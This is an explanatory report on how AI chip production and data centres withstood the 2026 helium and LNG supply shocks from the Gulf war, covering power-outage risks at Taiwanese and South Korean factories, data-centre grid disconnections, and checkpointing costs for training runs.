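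## Helium and other materials that chip factories use up

A lithography machine lasts for years, but a chip factory needs steady deliveries of the gases and chemicals it uses up. Most of them cost very little compared with the chips they help to make. In 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, which is cheap but has no good substitute. This tested how such a shortage affects AI hardware.

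### What helium does in a chip factory

Etching heats the wafer, and uneven temperatures would spoil the pattern. Factories therefore blow helium across the back of the wafer to carry the heat away quickly and evenly, as Chan (2026) explains in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. They also use helium to carry reactive chemicals into the chambers that deposit thin films. Helium helps them find leaks in vacuum equipment too, because its atoms slip through cracks too small for other gases. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that 40 to 50 percent of the machines at Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, use helium.

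Helium suits these jobs because it conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better but is flammable and reacts with many materials. Neon is also unreactive, but it conducts heat only about a third as well as helium. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a physicist who thinks neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

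Producers separate helium from natural gas, chill it into a liquid and ship it in insulated containers. Buyers can't store it in them for long, because the containers warm up after 35 to 48 days and the helium begins to escape. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* puts world production in 2025 at roughly 190 million cubic metres, including 81 million from the United States and 63 million from Qatar. The base price was about $12 per cubic metre, according to the US Geological Survey's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026).

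### The Gulf war and the lost supply

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. Iranian drones struck Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar produces its helium and liquefied natural gas (LNG), and the state company QatarEnergy stopped production. The Qatari defence ministry and QatarEnergy both announced the attack on 2 March, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026), published the same day. Tom's Hardware instead dates the strikes to 28 February, the day the war began.

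On 4 March QatarEnergy declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. By then, shipping had almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, Reuters reported in *Gas giant QatarEnergy throttles LNG supply by declaring force majeure* (2026). Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 and 19 March, and QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years.

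Lasting damage caused only a small part of the helium loss. The Energy Year's *Attacks to slash Qatar's LNG exports by 17%, revenues by $20 billion* puts that part at 8.8 million cubic metres a year, or 14 percent of Qatar's helium exports. That is less than 5 percent of world production. Most of the rest could return soon after the strait reopens. QatarEnergy's chief executive said in September that the company could resume normal operations within weeks, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026).

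The strait is still effectively shut. The United States and Iran signed a ceasefire memorandum in June, but American forces resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July (Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất*). By November Qatar was exporting about half as much LNG as before the war, mostly on tankers that had switched off their tracking signals (The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, 2026). LNG shipments are a poor guide to helium exports because helium leaves in containers on other ships. In late October the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said helium was still in short supply worldwide (Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026).

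### What people predicted and what happened

Many forecasts in March were alarming. Tom's Hardware based the headline of *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* on a narrower warning by Kornbluth, who had said that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their containers and requalify suppliers, which could take months. In late March, Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) reported that the shortage was already affecting production at VAT, a Swiss supplier of components to the chip industry.

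In May, the risk consultancy RANE warned of possible sporadic shortages and rationing by July in *How the Iran War Is Choking the World's Helium Flow* (2026). On 9 June, Kara wrote in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026) that East Asian factories had used up almost all of their emergency stocks and would have to ration helium over the next 90 days.

From the start, some analysts expected little damage. Hutcheson (2026), of the research firm TechInsights, forecast in March in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* that the loss would probably not affect chip sales. Oxford Economics reached a similar conclusion in April in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026). Even Chan's article, with its headline about shortages threatening the AI boom, cited experts who thought a full-blown crisis was unlikely.

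Chip production held up, as the optimists had predicted. After ten weeks, Hutcheson still found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). Petroni and Orru reported the same for Dow Jones in late June (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their operations had not suffered. At the end of July, Wang (2026) found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan (*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*).

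There is less evidence from the autumn. Polar told CBS News that one of its three helium suppliers had begun rationing deliveries, but Polar was still planning to double its production capacity. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant closing. Small losses of output could have gone unnoticed while chip prices were rising, but a long stoppage at a major factory would have been hard to hide.

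### Why the factories kept running

Underground storage replaced some of the missing helium. Gas companies keep reserves in salt caverns, where helium can stay for years because it doesn't have to remain liquid. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain analyst at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that these caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year. Linde, the largest industrial gas company, opened one in Texas in 2025 with a capacity of more than 85 million cubic metres. If that cavern was half full when the war began, it could have replaced all of Qatar's production for eight months.

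Helium stocks at the factories mattered mainly in the first weeks. One consultant told the *New York Times* that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, Kara gives 60 to 90 days, and other experts said TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had several months' worth. Even a 90-day supply would have run out in early June without new deliveries, so these stocks can't explain why production continued into the autumn. But they lasted long enough for deliveries to be reorganised. The war had trapped about 200 containers in the Middle East, each worth about $1 million, and Kornbluth expected the shortage to be worst while containers were being moved to new sources. Factories in Asia had a little more time because containers that had left Qatar before the war took several weeks to arrive.

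Recycling reduced the amount that some factories had to buy. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A company that recovers a share r of its helium and loses a share s of its purchases is short of

shortfall = (1 − r) × s

as a fraction of its normal use. Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. If TSMC's purchases followed the national pattern, losing all its Qatari helium would have left it short of only 9 to 18 percent of its needs. The drawback is that a factory that already recycles this much can't save much more in an emergency. Samsung also has a recycling system and is investing in wider use of it.

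Other suppliers, especially the United States, filled most of the remaining gap. American helium exports have risen 70 percent since the war began, CBS News reports. Intel and Micron already bought most of their helium from American sources, while South Korea had imported about 65 percent of its supply from Qatar. Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* cites a lower Barclays estimate of 55 percent from all the Gulf states together, but by either estimate South Korea had a lot of helium to replace.

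Chipmakers could also pay more than almost anyone else. Spot prices for helium doubled within weeks and had tripled by October, but spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market. Most buyers have long-term contracts, and their prices probably rose less. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected its efforts to secure supplies to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026. Suppliers also ration helium by importance, and Kornbluth expected them to put chip factories and hospitals first.

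### Who went without

The chip industry uses a fifth to a quarter of the world's helium. If it had kept getting its usual amount after a third of supply disappeared, and no reserves had been available, everyone else would have lost 41 to 44 percent of their supply. Helium stored in caverns made the average cut smaller, but some users still lost that much or more.

A laboratory at the University of Chicago uses helium to cool the magnets in machines for research on cancer and Alzheimer's drugs, and a magnet breaks if it gets too warm. The laboratory's supplier offered half of the previous year's amount. Joe Sachleben, the laboratory's head, told CBS News that the staff had to decide which machines to give up. A second supplier then warned that it was about to run out. There is no good count of how many other laboratories have faced the same choice, so the full effect on research of keeping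 chip factories supplied is unknown.

### When being cheap protects a buyer

Helium's price did not harm chipmakers during the shortage. At $12 per cubic metre, the whole chip industry's helium cost $460 million to $570 million a year, less than 2 percent of what SK Hynix alone plans to invest in 2026. Because helium was such a small share of their costs, chipmakers could afford to outbid other users for the two thirds of the world's supply that remained, which helped keep them from running out. The shortage therefore only partly fits Akimitsu's claim that cheap inputs threaten chipmakers by being unavailable and hardly at all through their price.

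That protection depends on how much is left to buy. The table assumes that chipmakers need 38 million to 48 million cubic metres a year and does not count reserves.

| Production no longer available | Remaining supply, million cubic metres a year | Remaining supply as a multiple of chipmakers' needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 4 to 5 |
| Qatar | 127 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Qatar and the United States | 46 | 1 to 1.2 |

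In the last case, factories outside the United States would compete with hospitals and laboratories for an amount of helium close to what the world's chip industry alone needs. Some of that helium would be Russian, which American and European sanctions restrict. American factories would have plenty if the cause was an export ban. Such a ban seems unlikely because American companies depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea, but a war, an accident or a severe domestic shortage could also reduce American exports.

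Money would also not help if supply fell so suddenly that factories ran out before containers could reach them, or if a government blocked sales. Governments restricted helium exports twice in 2026, although neither restriction seems to have been aimed at a particular buyer.

### The shift to American helium and China's export ban

Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). On 10 July, two days after the American strikes resumed, China temporarily banned all helium exports, effective immediately (Xinhua, *China imposes temporary export ban on helium*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said it imposed the ban to secure domestic supply and would adjust it as conditions changed (Xinhua, *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes*, 2026).

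China imports at least about 85 percent of its helium, with more than half of those imports coming from Qatar in recent years. China's temporary ban on helium exports could still hurt foreign buyers because Chinese companies had been reselling Russian helium abroad, including to Europe, according to Reuters' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). The effect was probably small. An economist at the French bank Natixis, cited in Point.md's *China a interzis exportul de heliu, esențial pentru producția de microcipuri*, considers China too minor an exporter to change world supply much.

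By mid-July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. All three now depend heavily on one country again, and Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC would compete for the same replacement supplies if American exports fell. Some of this year's American exports may have come from storage, which would make them hard to sustain.

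In October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. A department official said helium could become a single point of failure. Replacement supplies arrived in time to prevent this for the chip industry in 2026. The government had finished selling its own helium reserve in 2024. Companies are planning new production in Wyoming and elsewhere, but Kornbluth says start-ups have trouble raising money because they have no income yet.

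### Neon, gallium and rare earths

Neon supplies suffered a similar shock in 2022. The gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines is mostly neon, and Ukraine had supplied about half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. Its two main producers stopped work after Russia invaded. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers avoided major stoppages by using their stocks and buying more from China and elsewhere. South Korea responded by encouraging domestic production and new foreign sources of both neon and helium, but four years later it still bought most of its helium from Qatar.

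China's export controls on gallium and rare earths let its government decide who gets these materials, as it did when it banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. A gallium shortage would affect accelerators less directly than a helium shortage would, because processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are made mainly of silicon, while gallium goes into some of the power chips and optical parts around them.

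Rare earths matter mostly to the companies that build chipmaking equipment. The motors that move wafers contain rare-earth magnets, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025. That October it announced much wider rules, which covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths and called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. It suspended the wider rules in November as part of a trade truce with the United States. If China enforced such rules strictly, existing factories could keep running for a while, but equipment makers would have trouble supplying new machines and spare parts.

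## Electricity and fuel for the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea

A chip factory can store weeks' worth of helium but at most a few minutes' worth of electricity. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and both generate much of their electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG) that arrives by ship. The war that cut off Qatar's helium in 2026 also cut off its LNG.

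### How a brief outage ruins wafers

Lightning that strikes a distant power line can lower the voltage for a fraction of a second, long enough to switch off pumps, motors and control computers. An industry standard, SEMI F47, requires chipmaking machines to keep working when the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second, or to 80 percent for a full second, but deeper or longer dips may stop them.

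When a power cut stops a machine, the wafer inside is often lost. An etching machine cuts holes with plasma, an electrically charged gas, for a precise length of time. If the plasma goes out halfway, the holes are too shallow, and staff can't easily resume at the right point. Once the vacuum pumps stop, air and particles leak into the chambers. The fans that push filtered air through the clean room also stop, so dust settles on anything exposed. After the power returns, staff have to clean the rooms, pump out the chambers, bring each machine back to temperature and run test wafers through it before they can resume production.

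Ruined wafers can cost a factory more than the days it stands still, because wafers spend months in production. If a wafer normally spends L months in the factory, the outage ruins a share s of the wafers inside, and production then stops for D months, the loss in months of normal output is

loss = sL + D

Suppose wafers take four months to process, a power outage ruins 5 percent of those in production, and production resumes after three days. The factory loses 0.2 months of output from the ruined wafers and 0.1 months from the stoppage. Most wafers survive because they are waiting in sealed boxes between steps when the power fails.

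### Past outages

| Outage | Length | Recovery | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, South Korea, 2007 | Under a day | Next day | About $43 million |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, March 2018 | 30 minutes | Not published | 30,000–60,000 wafers, about $43 million |
| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, June 2019 | 13 minutes | About six weeks | Up to $339 million for Western Digital alone |
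| Samsung, Hwaseong, end of 2019 | About one minute | Two to three days | A few billion won (several million dollars) |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Several days | More than a month | About 71,000 wafers, 300 billion to 400 billion won |

The length of an outage is a poor guide to the damage. The 13-minute outage at Yokkaichi, in Japan, cost several times as much as the half-hour outage at Pyeongtaek. Western Digital (2019) reported that the Yokkaichi outage had affected both the buildings' own systems and the production machines, and expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019) found that the outage had affected all five factories there and that some were still not back to normal two weeks later. Nearly all the lines were running again by the end of July, according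 to Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*.

First reports can also exaggerate the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Power Outage Kills 3.5% Of Global Flash For March* (2018) relayed the figure of 60,000 affected wafers at Pyeongtaek, while TrendForce's *Wafers Affected by Power Outage at Pyeongtaek Fab Totaled 30K* (2018) counted half as many and expected no significant effect on the market. In 2007 some analysts thought Samsung might have lost a month's flash output, but TechSpot's *Samsung to boost chip production after power outage* reported that the company was running normally the next day and could save some of the wafers. AnandTech's *Samsung's Fab in Hwaseong Suffers Power Outage* put the Hwaseong outage at about a minute, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Hwaseong Chip Plant Out of Order for 3 Days* noted that Samsung had large stocks of memory to sell in the meantime. Memory stocks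 are now down to perhaps ten days' worth, so a similar accident at an HBM factory would affect customers much sooner.

When a winter storm left Texas short of power, the local utility told Austin's chip factories to shut down. Samsung had advance warning and stopped production in an orderly way, but it still needed more than a month to return to normal.

### What factories do about it

Batteries and flywheels keep the most sensitive machines running during voltage dips and the seconds that diesel generators need to start. The generators then power safety equipment, such as the fans that extract toxic gases, and some of the pumps and clean-air systems. They can run for as long as fuel arrives, but they are usually far too small to keep production going, and their main benefit is a quicker restart. A factory that draws 200 megawatts would need about a hundred large 2-megawatt generators to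 keep producing.

Some chipmakers generate part of their own power. SK Hynix has built gas-fired plants in South Korea, which can protect it from faults on the public grid but not from a national gas shortage.

A government can also protect chip factories in a power shortage by cutting off other users first. According to Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Taiwan has put grid stability and strategic industries ahead of households and lower-value manufacturers when power has been tight. This is a political choice, and Austin made the opposite one in 2021. Cutting off other users helps only in a shortage that the grid operator can manage, because a sudden fault can reach a chip factory before anyone has time to act. Taiwan's big blackouts of 2017, 2021 and 2022 began mainly with equipment faults and operating mistakes, when the country had plenty of fuel.

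### Taiwan's dependence on gas

Taiwan generated 48 percent of its electricity from gas in 2025, 35 percent from coal, 13 percent from renewables and 1 percent from nuclear power, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Its last reactor closed that May. TSMC uses 9 percent of the island's electricity, and its share may reach 15 percent around 2030.

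If Taiwan ran out of gas completely and its other power stations ran as usual, it would still generate 52 percent of its normal electricity output. Supplying TSMC in full would take 9 percentage points of that, leaving everyone else with 43 points instead of 91, a little under half their usual electricity. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that electronics and electrical manufacturing use nearly a quarter of Taiwan's power. Supplying that whole group in full would leave other users with just over a third of their normal electricity. TSMC also depends on chemical plants, gas suppliers and waterworks, so the government couldn't keep it running for long by supplying TSMC alone.

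Taiwan imported 23.81 million tonnes of LNG in 2025, a third from Qatar, a third from Australia and about a tenth from the United States, according to Gas Processing News' *Taiwan to ramp up purchases of U.S. natural gas this year* (2026). It keeps 12 days of LNG in reserve, compared with 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil, according to CSIS. Wright and Lin (2026), in *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, put the LNG reserve at 11 days. The legal minimum was still 11 days in late November, according to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026).

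### What an 11-day stock means

Taiwan would be 11 days from a blackout only if no ships arrived and power stations kept burning gas at the usual rate. If some ships still arrive, the stock has to cover only the gap between arrivals and use, and it doesn't shrink as long as arrivals keep up with use. The table gives gas use and arrivals as shares of normal use and shows the effect of a 14-day stock, which Taiwan will require from 2027.

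| Gas use | Gas still arriving | 11-day stock lasts | 14-day stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | two thirds | 33 days | 42 days |
| 90% | two thirds | 47 days | 60 days |
| 90% | 80% | 110 days | 140 days |
| 100% | none | 11 days | 14 days |
| 75% | none | 15 days | 19 days |

The first row shows the case in which Taiwan loses all its Qatari LNG and replaces none of it. In practice, Taiwan had a little longer, because ships that had left Qatar before the war were still at sea. From January to March it received 1.81 million tonnes of Qatari LNG, only about a tenth less than in a normal quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). But operators can't drain the tanks completely, and a typhoon can keep ships out of port for days.

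### The gas shock of 2026

No gas cargoes arrived in Taiwan from Qatar in April or May. Taiwan needed about seven a month to replace them, a trader told S&P Global. CPC, Taiwan's state oil and gas company, became Northeast Asia's most active buyer of spot cargoes (single shipments sold outside long-term contracts), buying one or two a week by one trader's estimate. American deliveries tripled to 1.33 million tonnes in March to May 2026, from 0.44 million in the same months of 2025, and gas also came from Canada and Cameroon. CPC also arranged mutual assistance with Japanese and South Korean buyers. The state utility, Taipower, bought more coal power from May to save gas (Ong, 2026, *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market*).

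In March the Atlantic Council warned that the summer could bring severe shortages and even rationing, because demand in July can be 40 percent higher than in February. But by May the government had reported no electricity shortage, and it did not ask the public to save power. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that officials brought forward winter planning when the fighting spread to the Red Sea in July, but that supply remained stable. On 24 November CPC said its stocks were above the legal minimum and it had secured supplies through the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2027.

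Most of these assurances come from the government and its own companies, which have reason to calm the public, but import data support them. Taiwan's LNG imports rose in March compared with a year earlier (LNG Prime's *Taiwan’s LNG imports up in March*). They fell in June and slipped again in September, by which time Australia and the United States supplied most of the gas (LNG Prime's *Taiwan’s LNG imports drop in June*). A shortage would reduce gas use, but Kpler's *Stronger June power-sector gas burn lifts Taiwan LNG demand* (2026) forecasts demand of 24.2 million tonnes for the whole of 2026, slightly more than Taiwan imported in 2025.

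There is no sign that a power shortage reduced chip output. The July survey of Asian chipmakers found no broad disruption from the loss of helium, which is indirect evidence because a power shortage would have stopped the same factories. TSMC also publishes its sales every month, so it would have had difficulty hiding a long stoppage.

Taiwan got through the shutdown mainly because it could pay more for LNG. The benchmark spot price in Northeast Asia rose from $10–11 per million British thermal units in late February to more than $25 in early March, S&P Global reports, and stayed around $20 through May. *Japan Set To Reclaim Title Of World's Top LNG Importer* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $28 at the start of December. At that price, a typical cargo of 70,000 tonnes costs about $100 million, compared with less than $40 million before the war. China, which also gets gas by pipeline, responded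 by importing less LNG, which left more for countries without pipeline gas. The shutdown had removed about a fifth of the world's LNG, but Taiwan's missing Qatari gas was only about 2 percent of world LNG trade.

The Taiwanese state has absorbed much of the cost. The economy ministry told legislators in October that the price of gas for power stations had risen by more than 70 percent since April and that Taipower had spent over NT$70 billion (about $2.3 billion) extra on gas by the end of August. CPC froze prices for industry and power stations again in December, although its pricing formula would have raised them (UDN's *穩定物價 中油：12月民生、工業天然氣不調整*). Nearly 70 percent of a NT$607.6 billion supplementary budget was meant for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. By October, CPC was too short of money to keep funding its gas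 infrastructure programme, so keeping energy cheap was delaying projects that would make supply safer. The legislature has since approved new funds for CPC.

### Gelsinger's warning and the ministry's reply

In November 2025, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel who now works in venture capital, called energy Taiwan's greatest problem, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In a July 2026 podcast interview, he said that if a Chinese blockade cut off Taiwan's energy, the economic damage would be worse than the Great Depression, and a chip factory that shut down could not resume work for 90 days.

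The economy ministry rejected this on 19 July. According to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026), it cited the industry's record through earthquakes and the pandemic, and its varied sources of oil and gas. The ministry said that almost no chip factory had stopped for more than a day because of an earthquake or typhoon in the 25 years since the major 1999 earthquake, and that Taipower had kept a reserve margin above 10 percent on 342 days of 2025.

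The ministry's answer mostly concerned earthquakes and reserve margins rather than a loss of fuel. After an earthquake the fuel is still there, and engineers can reconnect a factory within hours or days. The 1999 earthquake cut power to Taiwan's main chip district for several days. The reserve margin is the generating capacity above the day's demand, and a gas-fired station counts towards it only while it has gas. The ministry's best evidence is its handling of the Gulf war, but throughout that war ships from Australia and America could still reach Taiwan's ports, which a blockade would aim to prevent.

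Gelsinger's 90 days is longer than any recovery in the table of past outages. But each of those outages was confined to one area, so specialists and spare parts were available from elsewhere. After a long blackout across the island, every factory would need the same engineers at once, so 90 days doesn't seem absurd. If the outage also ruined 5 percent of the wafers, which normally take four months to make, the formula gives a loss of about 3.2 months of output. TSMC also packages its processors in Taiwan, so the same blackout would stop the assembly of finished accelerators.

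### Larger stocks, more gas and the return of nuclear power

CPC and Taipower are working to triple their LNG terminal and storage capacity to meet the 14-day requirement. In the Qatar example, the larger stock gives Taiwan nine more days to find new cargoes. Growing demand could gradually reduce that benefit. The ministry expects electricity use to rise by 2.5 percent a year from 2026 to 2035, or 28 percent over ten years. If gas use grew at the same rate, tanks that hold 14 days' supply today would hold only 11 by 2035.

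Gas use could grow faster still. The government plans 25 more gas-fired units, with a combined capacity of 26 gigawatts, to supply chip factories and AI data centres (Chuang, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*, 2026). To fuel them, CPC may invest up to $4.4 billion in an LNG project in Alaska and buy 6 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of current imports (Enerdata, *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project*, 2026). Shipments from Alaska would take only about ten days and avoid the Middle East, but they won't start before 2032.

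UA.News' *US share of Taiwan's LNG imports to exceed 20% in 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister expects the United States to supply more than 20 percent of the country's LNG imports in 2026 and perhaps 25 percent by 2029. Before the war, CPC's chairman had been aiming for 30 to 33 percent in 2026.

Reactors need new fuel only every year or two, so they would keep running if ships stopped coming. On 28 November, Taiwan's voters chose by 7.4 million to 4.6 million to end the policy of phasing out nuclear power, according to preliminary results in Eurasia Review's *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy* (2026). The vote doesn't restart any reactors by itself. AP's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026) lists the cabinet's conditions as assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus.

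The nuclear regulator approved Taipower's plan to restart the Maanshan plant in September, but further safety reviews are still required (ABC Color, *Taiwán respalda en referéndum el regreso de energía nuclear*, 2026). The inspections alone should take 18 months to two years (twclimateenergy, *Weathering the global energy storm*, 2026). CSIS puts the earliest restart at 2028 for Maanshan and around 2030 or later for a second plant, Kuosheng, and expects the two to meet at most a tenth of demand. If they supplied a tenth of Taiwan's electricity and replaced only gas, the gas share would fall from 48 to 38 percent. An 11-day stock of gas would then last nearly 14 days, about the same gain as the larger tanks will bring.

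### South Korea

South Korea entered the crisis in a stronger position than Taiwan. Nuclear power supplied nearly a third of its electricity in 2024 and gas a little over a quarter. Its LNG reserves are also much larger, according to the Atlantic Council. When full, the tanks of the state importer, Korea Gas Corporation, hold roughly 5.5 million tonnes, or about 45 days of imports at this year's rate. The legal minimum reserve is about nine days.

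South Korea imported 2.42 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) from the Middle East from January to September, down from 7.09 million tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. overtakes Middle East as LNG supplier to Korea*. Qatar delivered nothing from April to June or in August and September. Extra gas from North America replaced 85 percent of the loss, and total imports fell by 6.4 percent. Buying from further away solves only part of the problem. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, warned in September that trouble in the Strait of Malacca or the Taiwan Strait would be far more serious for South Korea than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

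South Korea may find it harder to get electricity to new factories than to find fuel. Samsung and SK Hynix are building large chip clusters at Yongin, south of Seoul, which should need roughly 15 gigawatts when complete, about a sixth of the country's record peak demand. Most big power stations are on the coasts, and the region around Seoul already uses far more power than it generates. Local opposition has delayed new transmission lines for years, including one from the east coast, where power stations have had to limit output because there are too few lines. The government therefore plans about 3 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at Yongin for the first factories. This should let them open sooner, but it will make more of the world's HBM production depend on imported LNG.

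## Electricity for AI data centres

A data centre usually loses at most a few minutes of computing in a power failure that would ruin wafers in a chip factory, because batteries take over almost instantly and software can resume from saved data. In a longer failure, every accelerator on the site stops once the backup supply runs out. A shortage of computing power can also develop more slowly, when new accelerators arrive before the grid can power them.

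### From a voltage dip to a shutdown

A short circuit on a power line pulls down the voltage across the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. A server's power supply stores enough energy for only about a fiftieth of a second. After that, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), typically a bank of batteries with fast electronic switches, has to power the server.

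The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, studied these systems after a large disturbance in 2024. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, some data centres have central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others have small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. The UPS returns the load to the grid if the voltage recovers, and otherwise its batteries last long enough for a backup generator to start. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

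Cooling can become a problem before the batteries run out, because chillers may take several minutes to restart after a dip. Suppose a rack draws 130 kilowatts, roughly what 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators and their supporting equipment use, and 100 litres of water circulate through it. If the chiller stops, the water warms by 0.3 degrees Celsius a second, or 20 degrees in about 65 seconds. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, projects a fourfold rise in the power density of AI servers between 2025 and 2027. With four times the heat and the same amount of water, the 20-degree rise would take about 16 seconds. Operators therefore put pumps on backup power and often keep tanks of cold water. If cooling doesn't return in time, the accelerators slow down and then switch off to prevent damage.

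### When data centres leave the grid together

The same backup systems can disturb the grid. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked correctly and each voltage dip lasted less than 70 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid.

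NERC found that utilities had not disconnected any of the load. Many data centres had controls that counted voltage dips and switched the site to backup power, typically after three dips within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until staff switched it back. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle.

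Grid operators keep spare generation ready in case a large power station fails, but they had not planned for losing so much demand at once. If such a loss pushes voltage or frequency too high, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and a fault that no customer noticed could grow into a blackout. The 2024 event did not come close to causing one.

PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., later lost another 1,500 megawatts of load in Virginia in February 2025 and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, after a single line failed, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage and caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 megawatts of load, to switch as well, which shows that one wave of disconnections can set off another. PJM's total load fell by nearly 4 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts,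 and its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

Each data centre had a good reason to disconnect. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs the operator almost nothing, while a rack that loses power can be very costly. Developers copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices now respond the same way. Savalia wants data centres to stay connected to the grid during brief dips. Some could do this by changing settings, but others would need new equipment that takes years to arrive.

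NERC asked the industry to adopt better practices in September 2025, after disturbances that planning studies had not predicted (described in a draft of its next alert; NERC, 2026). Most companies' answers showed that they lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), with seven recommended actions. For example, it recommended that grid companies collect data centres' backup settings, test new sites with voltage 10 percent above and below normal, and install recorders that capture how the sites respond to faults. The companies had to report on their progress by August but faced no penalty if they had not taken the recommended actions.

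Binding rules are arriving more slowly. Texas's ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file enforceable national standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). However, PJM expects NERC's first standards to leave out ride-through, which should follow in 2027.

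### What an outage costs a training run

Accelerators that train a large model together exchange results every few seconds, so when some of them stop, the rest have to wait. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Frequent saving takes up time, but infrequent saving means losing more work in each failure. If each save takes δ minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures occur every M minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

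share lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the run has to repeat, which averages half an interval per failure. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives a rule known as the Young/Daly formula:

T = √(2δM)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. A power cut then destroys about 9.5 minutes of work on average, in addition to the downtime.

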